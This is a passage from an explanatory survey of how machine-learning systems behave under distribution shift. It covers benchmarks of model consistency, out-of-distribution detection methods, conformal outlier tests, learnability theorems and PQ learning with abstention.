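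The spread in accuracy persisted when Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten training runs. Heavy data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. One possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other. When Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 test sets from a few images and many altered copies of each, accuracy varied much more from model to model.

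Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study a case small enough to work out by hand. Three people each vote $+1$ or $-1$, and a network must learn the majority. In the training data, the first two voters never both vote $-1$. That leaves six of the eight combinations, and the network sees all of them. Two formulas that fit them perfectly are

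$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3).$$

The left-hand formula is the true majority. The other differs from it only when the first two voters both vote $-1$. If the third then votes $+1$, the majority is $-1$ but the formula gives $+1$.

The true majority formula multiplies three votes together, while the other multiplies at most two. Abbe and colleagues prove that several simple kinds of network, trained in the standard way on functions of a few variables, learn the formula that puts as little weight as possible on products of many variables. In their experiments, Transformers (the networks behind most language models) tend to do the same, though changes to the network or the task can weaken this effect. So a network is likely to learn the wrong formula here and still have no training error.

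When the training data don't determine a learner's answer, its inductive bias does, as in the no-free-lunch argument. Researchers who know the bias can predict the learner's answers on unseen cases, as Abbe and colleagues do, but they need separate knowledge of the task to tell whether those answers are right.

A better test score sometimes indicates worse performance on inputs from a different source. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and the inputs contain nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the answer. A model can fit the wrong labels by relying on these features, and this may add little error on the training source but a lot on a source where the features vary more. Across a set of models, accuracy on the two sources can then be negatively correlated, so the model with the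 best test score can be one of the worst on the new source. The paper also proves a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on the new source under conditions of this kind.

### Language models and small changes to easy questions

It is hard to say which inputs are familiar to a language model, because its training data include so much of what people have written. Researchers can still change a question slightly and check whether the model still answers correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues did this in November 2026 in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

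Kelly and colleagues at Google kept a question only if at least one of five leading models had failed it in four tries and at least three out of four people had solved it. They then wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but required the same skill. The final test has 136 families of four questions each, many with images. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it attempted each question in a family four times.

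| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Part of the drop occurs because a model has 16 chances to fail instead of one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would pass about 70% of the families. It passes 92.4% because it tends to fail the same few questions every time.

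The variants were not much harder than the originals. Among the twelve best models, consistency on originals and variants differed by at most 4.5 points. So average performance was similar on slightly different questions, but success on one question was weak evidence of success on the other questions in its family. When one of these models failed in a family, it usually had trouble with exactly one of the four questions. Often many models failed the same one. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers.

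As with ImageNet, the ranking stayed the same and the differences grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on families. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Without them, Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%.

The questions come from a pool that was difficult for earlier models, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores on single tries, and they did not repeat the questions or try the variants.

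About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at low effort instead of high, its score fell by 42.4 points on families in mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3.1 points on those in vision. About another 8% of the wrong answers look like a direct effect of familiar training data. In these, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, such as by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition Kelly and colleagues had changed.

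## Can a learner tell that an input is unlike its training data?

If a program could recognize inputs unlike its training data, it could pass them to a person instead of guessing. Researchers call recognizing such inputs out-of-distribution detection, or open-set recognition when the inputs belong to new classes. The obvious signal is the program's confidence. An insect classifier should have low confidence on a photograph of a leaf, so the biologists could check the lowest-confidence photographs by hand.

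### Confidence compares only the known classes

A neural network that sorts images into 54 groups computes a score $\ell_k$, called a logit, for each group. It turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{e^{\ell_1} + \cdots + e^{\ell_{54}}}.$$

The probabilities for the 54 insect groups add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "not an insect". Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and it measures how much better one group fits than the others. A leaf can therefore get high confidence if it fits one group badly and the other 53 far worse.

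Suppose a simple classifier tells mayflies from stoneflies by length alone. Its boundary is at 8 mm, and each extra millimetre adds 2 to the log odds of "stonefly". It labels a 10 mm insect a stonefly with 98% confidence. It labels a 30 mm twig a stonefly with near certainty, because the twig is much further from the boundary, even though no training example was anywhere near that long. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would therefore accept the twig but reject an 8 mm stonefly, which gets a confidence of 50%.

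Dietterich traces the problem to discriminative training, which adjusts only the boundaries between classes. It usually gives higher accuracy than generative training, which models what each class looks like, but it assigns every possible image to one of the known classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether any known label is right. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so classifiers are unsure about them even though they come from the training source. Researchers measure how well a score separates such photographs from novel ones with the AUROC, the chance that a random novel image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Confidence-based scores reached only about 60% on this task, where guessing gives 50%. On photographs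 of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class, the classifier was as confident as on familiar images. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* also distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones.

### Insects and letters

Dietterich's conference talk *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) describes how his insect project ran into this problem early. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of the 54 groups, and the classifier was right about 90% of the time. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects and the world about 76,000, and the nets also caught leaves and twigs. The team tried rejecting images on which the classifier had low confidence. A stricter threshold accepts fewer unfamiliar objects but rejects more of the known insects. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were above 20%.

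In a net of 900 known insects and 100 other items, an error rate of 20% means that the system accepts 20 of the other items as known insects and rejects 180 of the known insects. Most of the 260 items it rejects would therefore be known insects. Dietterich judged this error rate unacceptably high.

The group then tried a separate anomaly detector that screens each input before it reaches the classifier. They used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a case from the rest, on the theory that odd cases need fewer. They trained it on the letters A and B from a public collection of printed letters and used C to Z as the novel letters. It did better than a test based on the classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

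### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The insect figure dates from 2011, and Dietterich published the letter test in 2017. Researchers now compare detectors on standard image collections. They usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then report the share of novel images it accepts. They call novel images "near" if they resemble the known classes and "far" otherwise.

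Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores still accept more than 60% of novel images, averaged over 14 image classifiers and several collections of novel images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that plain softmax confidence accepts 51% of images far from the training data. Newer methods use models trained on both images and text. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares each image with the names of the known classes and with other "negative" texts, and *Vision Also You Need* (2026) queries a language model that also handles images. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares four scores that use only an ordinary classifier.

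| Source | Familiar images | Novel images | Novel images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* (softmax baseline) | ImageNet | Three far collections | 51% | 85% |
| *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch* | ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 52–57% | 80–85% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 61% | 84% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | Textures (far) | 18% | 97% |
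| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 37% | 92% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 0.00% | 100% |
| *Vision Also You Need* | Average of several tests | Far collections | 4% | 99.6% |

Detecting far novelty is close to solved on these tests, but detecting near novelty is still hard. If the scores of familiar and novel images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 84% corresponds to an equal error rate of about 24%. That is no better than the insect system's result in 2011, though ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 classes. Improving detection of one kind of novelty can also worsen detection of another. The new score in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch* performed much better on far images but consistently worse on SSB-hard, a collection of near images.

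A learner can also score well on average and still make confident mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 97%, yet the network classified some of the clothes as digits with near-total confidence. Valdenegro-Toro concludes that the field is far from a general solution.

### Distance in a network's features

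If confidence is the wrong quantity, a detector could instead measure how far an input is from the training data. Comparing raw pixels works badly, so most methods compare features, the numbers a network computes just before its logits. But a network learns only the features its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and a standard distance measure detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%.

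Even features that distinguish novel images may be hard to identify. When Li and colleagues used examples of the novel images to choose which directions in feature space to measure, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one collection of novel images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

Dietterich reports that on CIFAR-100, with 80 classes known and 20 novel, two distance-based detectors applied to a network's features had AUROCs of 51% and 44%, no better than guessing. Dietterich also reports that in another network, trained on six classes, training had pushed images of the known classes away from the centre of feature space. Most novel images stayed near the centre, where a method that looks for outliers will not find them.

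The size of the largest logit worked better, with an AUROC of 72% on CIFAR-100 and between 73% and 91% on other tests. Dietterich's explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that novel objects activate fewer of the network's learned features, so their logits are smaller. To test this, Dietterich and a colleague blurred the objects in photographs and recorded which features changed. Most of the logit came from features that respond to the presence of something familiar. The detector therefore responds to the absence of familiar parts, not to the presence of unfamiliar ones. It would accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, and might reject an ordinary elephant standing behind a tree.

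Larger networks trained on more varied data have richer features, which is probably why the newer methods do so well on images far from the training data. Performance on images near the training data is improving slowly. Li and colleagues gave a linear classifier the features of a very large network trained on internet-scale data. They also gave it labelled examples of both familiar and novel images, which no real detector has. Its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect.

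### A test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Conformal prediction methods give any score a guaranteed error rate by ranking it among the scores of held-out cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study how to use them to detect novel inputs in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Suppose the biologists have a detector that scores each photograph for familiarity, and they want it to flag at most 10% of known insects as unfamiliar.

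1. They set aside nine photographs of known insects that played no part in building the detector. This is the calibration set.
2. They compute the nine scores: 0.35, 0.48, 0.52, 0.60, 0.66, 0.71, 0.77, 0.83 and 0.90.
3. They score a new photograph $x$ and count how many calibration scores are no higher than its score $s(x)$.
4. They compute its p-value from the count, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set:

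$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

5. They flag the photograph as novel if the p-value is at most 0.1.

Two calibration scores are below 0.50, so a photograph with that score has a p-value of 3/10 and passes. No calibration score is below 0.20, so a photograph with that score has a p-value of 1/10 and the biologists flag it.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new photograph shows a known insect from the same source, the ten photographs are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Ignoring ties, each is then equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one triggers a false alarm one time in ten. This holds even if the detector is poor. The number of calibration photographs limits how strict the test can be. With $n$ of them, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99.

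The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set may produce many more false alarms. With nine photographs, the chance that the true rate is above 20% is $0.8^9$, or 13%. With 999, the rate is usually within 2 points of the target. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for most calibration sets individually, though these tend to detect fewer outliers.

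Testing a whole batch takes extra care because every p-value depends on the same calibration set. The biologists could use Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, to test whether a net contains anything novel. Unless they correct for the shared calibration data, the test's nominal 5% false-alarm rate rises to 20.5% when both samples are large and the catch is three times the size of the calibration set.

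There is no such guarantee for misses. A leaf with a familiarity score of 0.80 gets a p-value of 8/10 and passes as an insect, and if every leaf scores that high, the test misses them all. Random scores would have the same false-alarm guarantee and miss 90% of the leaves. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) makes the same point about weak scores in general, which can give valid p-values but few discoveries. The miss rate depends on the scores that inputs from the novel source receive, and the calibration set contains no information about those.

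The false-alarm guarantee can fail too. If the lighting changes, known insects in new photographs are no longer exchangeable with those in the calibration set, and the false-alarm rate can take any value. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) considers calibration sets that contain outliers, which usually make the test too cautious about flagging new ones. If the lowest of the nine scores were 0.15 and came from an unnoticed leaf, a new leaf with a score of 0.20 would get a p-value of 2/10 and would not be flagged.

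### When is detection learnable?

A better score might lower the miss rate, but is there a method that finds one whatever the novel source is? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, turn this into a question of learning theory. Let $p$ be the source of familiar cases and $q$ the source of novel ones, for which the right answer is always "novel". A share $\alpha$ of future cases comes from $q$, so a predictor's error is

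$$L^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,L_p(h) + \alpha\,L_q(h).$$

The learner is trained on $n$ labelled cases from $p$ and none from $q$. Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs $(p,q)$ if there is one algorithm whose expected error is within $\epsilon(n)$ of the best in the hypothesis class for every pair and every $\alpha$, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires, for every pair and every $\alpha$,

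$$\min_h L^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\min_h L_p(h) + \alpha\min_h L_q(h).$$

The right side uses the best predictor for the familiar case and the best predictor for the novel case, while the left side uses the same predictor for both. The two sides are equal only if a single predictor can be best for both cases.

This condition fails when the sources overlap. Suppose the photographs are so coarse that 20% of insects and 50% of leaves produce the same blurred shape, and everything else is easy to tell apart. A predictor that always answers "novel" makes no errors on leaves, and one that accepts everything can make no errors on insects, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single predictor must either accept the blurred shape, and be wrong on 50% of leaves, or reject it, and be wrong on 20% of insects.

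| Share of leaves in the net | Error if the predictor accepts the shape | Error if it rejects the shape |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 90% | 45% | 2% |

The training sample contains only insects, so it is the same in both rows. Whichever choice the learner makes, it is badly wrong for some net, and more photographs of insects won't help.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable over all non-overlapping pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, even when the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension, which is enough for ordinary learning. For neural networks, detection is learnable over all these pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size meet this condition. A learner could accept only the images it has already seen, and its error on familiar cases would be the missing mass, the total probability of the familiar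 images it has not yet seen. This error shrinks to zero as the learner sees more images, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, so the learner could need too many examples for this to be practical.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, January 2025) strengthened this result. The definition above is uniform, meaning that one sample size must be enough for every pair of sources. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, where the learner may collect as much data as the particular source requires. They prove that even this kind of learner can fail when the sources don't overlap, whatever the hypothesis class.

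To see why, imagine that familiar cases are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for one tiny gap, and that every novel case is the same number inside that gap. Any finite sample leaves gaps everywhere. A learner that rejects everything in them will reject almost every new familiar case, since new numbers hardly ever repeat old ones, but one that accepts them may also accept the gap that contains the novel number. Garov and Chaudhuri show that, in general, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all non-overlapping pairs. If 10% of cases are novel ($\alpha = 0.1$), that bound is 9%, while a program that never flags anything has an error of only 10%.

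Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension and contains a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri then work out which further assumptions are enough to make detection learnable.

| Assumption about the sources | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the source? |
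|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes, if familiar cases fit in a region of known size | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes no faster than a known limit | Yes, if familiar cases fit in a region of known size | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
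| The same, and familiar cases also have a density | Not in two or more dimensions | Yes |

If the width of the gap between familiar and novel inputs is known, the learner can accept every input that is closer than that width to some training case and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel case, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. However, this method can require a huge amount of data. If the familiar region is ten gaps wide in each of ten dimensions, it contains ten billion cells one gap wide, and image features often have hundreds of dimensions.

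Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable under some conditions. If only finitely many familiar sources are possible, it is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single predictor is nearly best on both the familiar cases and every allowed novel source. It is also learnable when the class of predictors has limited complexity and contains a perfect predictor, and the familiar and novel cases together fill a known space at a fairly even density. Fang and colleagues take these results as support for detection when novel cases are far from familiar ones, but warn that the two may overlap when they are close, and they don't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

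These theorems are consistent with the good results on far images. They are about detectors that must succeed on every allowed pair of sources, while a benchmark contains only a few pairs, which were not chosen to be as hard as possible. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data have convenient properties, such as a gap.

### A detector needs an assumption about novelty

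Every positive result above assumes something about the novel source as well as the familiar one. Li and colleagues show that an assumption about the novel source would be needed even if the familiar source were known perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the best novelty score for an input $x$ is the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the density of the familiar source and $q$ is the density of the novel one, so knowing $p$ is not enough to compute it.

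In one example, familiar cases follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact density $p$ of the familiar cases and flags improbable values will flag numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A detector that flags large numbers has no model of $p$, but its AUROC is 92.1%. If the novel cases are around −2 instead, the first detector still gets 85.5% and the second drops to 7.9%. Flagging improbable values relies on the assumption that novel cases occur where familiar ones are rare, which is sensible when people know nothing else.

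Measuring a model's uncertainty about its own parameters doesn't avoid the problem. One way to measure it is to train several networks and check how much they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. Li and colleagues experimented with such a model and found that more training data made it worse at novelty detection.

The most direct approach is outlier exposure, in which developers add images from outside the known classes and train the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. *AOE* (2026) uses a common setup in which the network learns 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other 800 supply the outliers. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection of unfamiliar images in most collections but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions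 of the familiar images, because the network had learned to give low confidence to too many inputs.

Developers can instead add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Valdenegro-Toro recommends training on outliers only when people know what kind to expect. The biologists can reasonably expect leaves and twigs, but not an invasive species that nobody has yet seen in the stream.

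Du's doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), develops two other sources of outliers. The first is a program that synthesizes them, which in one version is an image generator. The second is unlabelled data from deployment. An algorithm picks likely outliers from this data and trains a detector on them.

Using unlabelled data is the stronger reply because it changes the problem that the impossibility theorems describe. In the example of the blurred shape, clearly recognizable insects make up 80% of the training photographs. If they make up 72% of the unlabelled photographs from a new net, then 90% of the items are insects, and the learner should accept the blurred shape. If they make up 8%, then 10% of the items are insects, and the learner should reject it. The overlap still causes an error of 5% in the first case and 2% in the second, but the learner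 can now make the better choice. This works only if the share of insects that look blurred has stayed the same and the unlabelled data already contain the kind of novelty in question.

Dietterich describes an easier task for cases where some delay is acceptable. A program compares the latest $k$ inputs with the $k$ before them and raises an alarm if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. A large batch can reveal a shift that no single photograph would. By the time the alarm sounds, however, the classifier will already have labelled some of the new items as insects.

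## What can be guaranteed if the learner may decline to answer or ask for help?

A learner that may decline to answer only has to recognize the inputs on which it might be wrong, not every unfamiliar input. With enough information about the rule that determines the right answers, it can do this for inputs from any new source.

Suppose the right answer for an insect larva is "yes" if its length falls within a certain interval and "no" otherwise. The biologists know this much, but not where the interval starts or ends. All their training larvae are shorter than 6 mm, and a new stream contains larvae up to 10 mm long. What the learner can say about the long ones depends on the training answers:

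- Larvae between 3 and 5 mm were all "yes", and the nearest "no" answers came at 2.9 and 5.1 mm. Every interval that fits ends before 5.1 mm, so a 9 mm larva must be a "no", although the biologists have never seen one that long. The learner has to decline only between 2.9 and 3 mm and between 5 and 5.1 mm.
- Larvae were "no" below 3 mm and "yes" from there up to 6 mm. The interval could end anywhere above 6 mm, so the learner declines to answer for every longer larva.
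- Every training larva was a "no". The interval could lie between two neighbouring training lengths or above 6 mm, but it fits in only one such gap. If the biologists can accept 50 errors, the learner can answer "no" everywhere except in gaps that contain more than 50 new larvae. To find those gaps, it needs the lengths of the new larvae but not their answers.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use a similar example to introduce what they call PQ learning. The learner receives $n$ labelled cases from the training source $p$ and $n$ unlabelled cases from a new source $q$, which can be any distribution. A single rule $f$, from a known class of VC dimension $d$, gives the right answers for both. The learner returns a predictor $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it will answer. With high probability, both of these must be small:

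$$\Pr_{x\sim q}\left(x\in S \text{ and } h(x)\ne f(x)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim p}\left(x\notin S\right).$$

So the predictor must rarely answer new cases wrongly and rarely decline familiar ones. The definition doesn't limit how often it declines new cases, because $q$ might produce only cases that nobody could answer from the training data. But the rate of declining new cases can exceed the rate for familiar ones by at most the total variation distance between the sources, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event.

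Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Choose a predictor $h$ in the class that makes no errors on the labelled cases.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with $h$ on every labelled case but disagrees with it on many of the new cases not yet rejected. "Many" means more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all the new cases.
3. Reject every input on which $h$ and the rival disagree.
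4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rival is left.

Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new cases, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. When the search ends, $h$ makes few errors on the new cases it still accepts. The true rule $f$ fits all the labelled cases, so if $h$ still disagreed with $f$ on many accepted cases, $f$ would be a rival and the search would continue. The algorithm also rejects few familiar cases. It never rejects a labelled one, because every rival agrees with $h$ there, and a VC argument extends this to most other cases from $p$.

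The theorem sets

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an error rate of at most $2\varepsilon$ on new cases and a rejection rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on familiar ones. Intervals have VC dimension 2. With 10,000 larvae from each stream and 95% confidence, the limits are 26% and 13%. With a million from each, they are 3.1% and 1.5%. For linear classifiers on small colour images, limits of 10% and 5% take about as many images as estimating the divergence did, nearly 200 million from each source.

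These rates are slower than in ordinary learning, where error shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$ if the class contains the true rule and the source stays the same. Here it shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do better.

The theorem is consistent with the proofs that no detector works for every novel source, because Rejectron isn't designed to detect novelty. In the first larva example, a 9 mm larva is certainly novel, but Rejectron would accept it because all the remaining rules agree about it. In the example with odd and even hundredths, it would decline to answer on the even ones.

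The unlabelled cases are essential. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this by training classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. In one test, half the images were capitals. In another, an adversary took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 almost identical copies of it. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% with the capitals and 77% with the copies. Each copy looks like an ordinary letter, so only the number of copies is suspicious. A simple method that learns to tell test images from training images kept errors and rejections low on both tests, given a suitable threshold.

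### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron has to repeatedly find the best-fitting predictor in a class, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, weakened this requirement. Their algorithm splits the inputs according to $h$'s answer. Within each part, it trains classifiers to pick out inputs that clearly come from the new source. These classifiers may miss new inputs but must almost never flag familiar ones. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this kind of one-sided learning. Both are probably harder than ordinary learning but easier than learning from data with arbitrary wrong labels.

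Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by allowing a cruder response. Their learner receives the same two samples, but it either rejects the new source or accepts it and returns a predictor for all of it. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability.

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its predictor's error on the new source is at most $\varepsilon$.
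- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness holds for any new source. This is a stronger guarantee than the conformal tests offered, because they limited false alarms but not misses. Completeness is much weaker, because it guarantees acceptance only when nothing has changed. The learner may therefore reject a whole winter's photographs because of a harmless change in the light.

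One of their methods compares the two samples by their averages of the features and of products of up to $k$ features. If any of these differ noticeably, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training data and answers with the polynomial's sign. This works for classes in which every rule lies between two polynomials of degree $k$ that are close to each other. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the averages match, polynomials that are close on the training source are also close on the new one.

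The method is fast for linear classifiers, decision trees and some other classes if the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. But for convex regions, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of features, while ordinary learning needs time exponential in roughly the square root of that number. Ignoring constants, 100 features would take $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10}$.

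### Three results from May 2026

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that when the training distribution can be anything, rejecting a whole source is computationally as hard as deciding about each input, though it seems much easier. A learner that rejects a source has detected a difference between two samples. If it used $m$ cases, some test on a single case can tell the sources apart slightly better than chance, with an advantage of about $1/m$. The proof combines many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the learner accepts, and its predictor is reliable there. In others, nearly all the cases come from the new source, and the combined method declines to answer. The remaining regions contain hardly any new cases, so errors there matter little.

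PQ learning is probably intractable for linear classifiers when the training distribution is arbitrary, so by the equivalence, rejecting whole sources is probably intractable too. But Klivans and colleagues showed that a learner can do PQ learning efficiently for linear classifiers if, before it sees any of the new cases, it may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead assume a well-behaved training distribution and make PQ learning much faster. Their algorithm fits a predictor. Among inputs that receive the same prediction, it looks for a polynomial in the features whose average is much larger on the new cases than on the training cases. It rejects the inputs on which the polynomial is largest and searches again. Each step removes a far larger share of the new cases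 than of the training cases. For rules that list $s$ alternative combinations of yes-or-no facts, the exponent in the running time falls from about $\sqrt{s}$ to about $\log^2 s$.

The third paper concerns programs that take a series of actions. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, give the example of a self-driving car that learned on dry roads and then meets a blizzard. The learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in the training environment. From the new environment it has only the situations the same expert passed through, as in dashcam footage that doesn't record the steering. It picks one policy that fits the recorded actions, along with a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit them. The program follows its policy and stops when a validator would take a different action.

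If Rejectron were applied separately to each step, the amount of data needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. The validators remove that factor by checking the whole sequence, but the data requirement is still large. For a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 2.1 million recordings from each environment are enough to keep the chance of stopping in the training environment below 10% and the extra cost in the new environment below 10% of the maximum possible. That cost includes only what happens before the program stops, although stopping may also be dangerous, for example on a motorway in a blizzard.

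### One rule for old and new inputs

All these guarantees assume that one rule gives the right answers for old and new inputs, and most also assume that this rule belongs to a known class. Suppose the right answer for larvae is "yes" between 3 and 5 mm and again between 8 and 9 mm. The learner's class contains only single intervals, so in the first example every rule that fits gives "no" for an 8.5 mm larva. The learner gives the same wrong answer instead of declining, because abstention protects only against errors on new inputs where the candidate rules disagree.

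The theorems don't cover a leaf in the biologists' net, because it has no right name. Rejectron might still decline to name it if rival predictors happened to disagree about leaves, but this isn't guaranteed. Goldwasser and colleagues also exclude changes in the rule itself, such as a new law about which images are illegal.

The theory can tolerate small violations, at a price. Take the rule in the class with the lowest combined error on the two sources, and suppose it errs on 0.1% of training cases and 1% of new ones. Suppose also that no rule in the class does better than 0.1% on the training cases. If the learner may reject 5% of familiar cases, Chandrasekaran and colleagues limit its error on new cases to

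$$1\% + \frac{0.1\% + 0.1\%}{0.05} = 5\%,$$

plus a term that shrinks with more data. If it may reject 10%, the limit falls to 3%. Some of this price is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule errs on up to 1% of cases from each source, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its rejection rate are both below 3.5%.

The burden of declining depends on what happens to the rejected cases. If 40% of the larvae in a new stream are longer than 6 mm, and the training answers leave those undecided, a person has to examine 40% of the catch. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the burden may also be uneven. For example, a program that learned mostly from light-skinned faces might decline mostly on dark-skinned ones. In such cases, they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning.

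### Counting mistakes one at a time

PQ learning requires a batch of new inputs in advance, but a medical program may have to make a decision about each patient as they arrive. In online learning, the learner sees an input, predicts the answer and then finds out the correct one. The theory bounds the total number of mistakes without assuming that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, so an adversary may choose them.

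Suppose a class contains a million rules and one of them is always right. The learner can predict the answer that most of the remaining rules give, then discard every rule that was wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many cases arrive.

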